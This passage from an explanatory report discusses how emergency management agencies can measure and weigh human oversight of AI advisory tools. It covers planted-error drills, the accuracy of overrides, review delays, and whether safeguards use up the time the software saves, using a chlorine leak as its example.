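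Teams run the same exercise with and without the AI tool, and the agency records their times and errors. If a team needs 14 minutes to set a cordon without the tool when it is introduced and 22 minutes a year later, the team is losing the ability to take over, even if it needs only 6 minutes with the tool.

One measure of oversight is the share of planted errors that staff catch. The agency puts wrong advice into exercises or copies of past incidents, never into a live emergency. If staff catch 24 of 40 errors, the rate is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 75%. Staff who expect a test will be more alert than usual, so the agency should spread the errors over months.

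To measure **the share of overrides that were right**, a reviewer later judges which decision was right each time someone rejected the advice, ideally without knowing which one came from the software. By the earlier formula for errors after review, checking reduces errors only when more than half of the overrides are right. In that example, only 20 of the call handler's 50 overrides were right.

This figure is misleading on its own. An officer whose only override in a year is correct scores 100%, even if she misses every other error. The agency has to read the figure together with the share of planted errors caught, and should also weigh the results by the harm they cause.

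To measure the minutes added by review, the system logs when the advice appeared and when someone acted on it. The average can hide the worst delays, so the agency should also report the slowest tenth of cases. It should also note whether anything else was holding up the response, because review doesn't cause a delay if it finishes while crews are still waiting for a clear road.

### Do the safeguards use up the time saved?

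Safeguards sometimes take less time than the software saves. Suppose specialists need 25 minutes to compare shelter with evacuation by hand, and the software needs 2. The commander spends 15 seconds stating her view, the duty officer spends a minute checking the wind with a crew, and the commander spends another minute studying which streets are at risk. These safeguards add 2 minutes and 15 seconds, so the town still gets its decision nearly 21 minutes sooner.

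Running the same checks on the hospital notice would take longer than the two minutes or so that automation might save. This is a reason to send the first notice without review, but not to drop the checks on evacuation. The delay formula also supports sending the first notice without review, because a false notice does little harm.

Drills also take time, though not during the emergency. In the earlier example, a small office saved 33 minutes on each of two situation reports a week, or about 57 hours a year. If three staff attend two four-hour drills a year, that takes 24 hours, more than 40% of the saving. The tool may still be worth having for an office that small, but its business case should include the drills. If the necessary safeguards take more time than a tool saves, the agency should do without the tool, because dropping the safeguards instead would save staff time but leave people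 to suffer from the tool's errors.

### The missing evidence on levels of control

SAPEA found no evidence yet on which level of human control is adequate for which use of AI in crisis management. The chlorine table is therefore a reasoned proposal. Researchers would have to measure both the delay and the errors to determine whether a person should approve a public warning or only watch as the software sends it.

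Research on weapons, automated vehicles and health care can suggest what to test, but its results may not transfer to emergency management. A driver supervises one car, while the chlorine leak involves a call handler, a commander, a duty officer, a hospital and several pieces of software that affect one another. A level of control that works for each of them separately could still fail if the commander and the duty officer each believe the other has checked the wind.

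Agencies could start to fill the gap with exercises they already run. In a simulated gas leak, some teams would approve each public message, and others would watch the software send messages and step in if necessary. If the organisers assigned teams at random and planted the same errors for every team, they could compare how many people each arrangement would have protected and how many it would have sent into the gas. The result would apply only to that kind of leak and that tool, and the agency would have to repeat the test after a major update.
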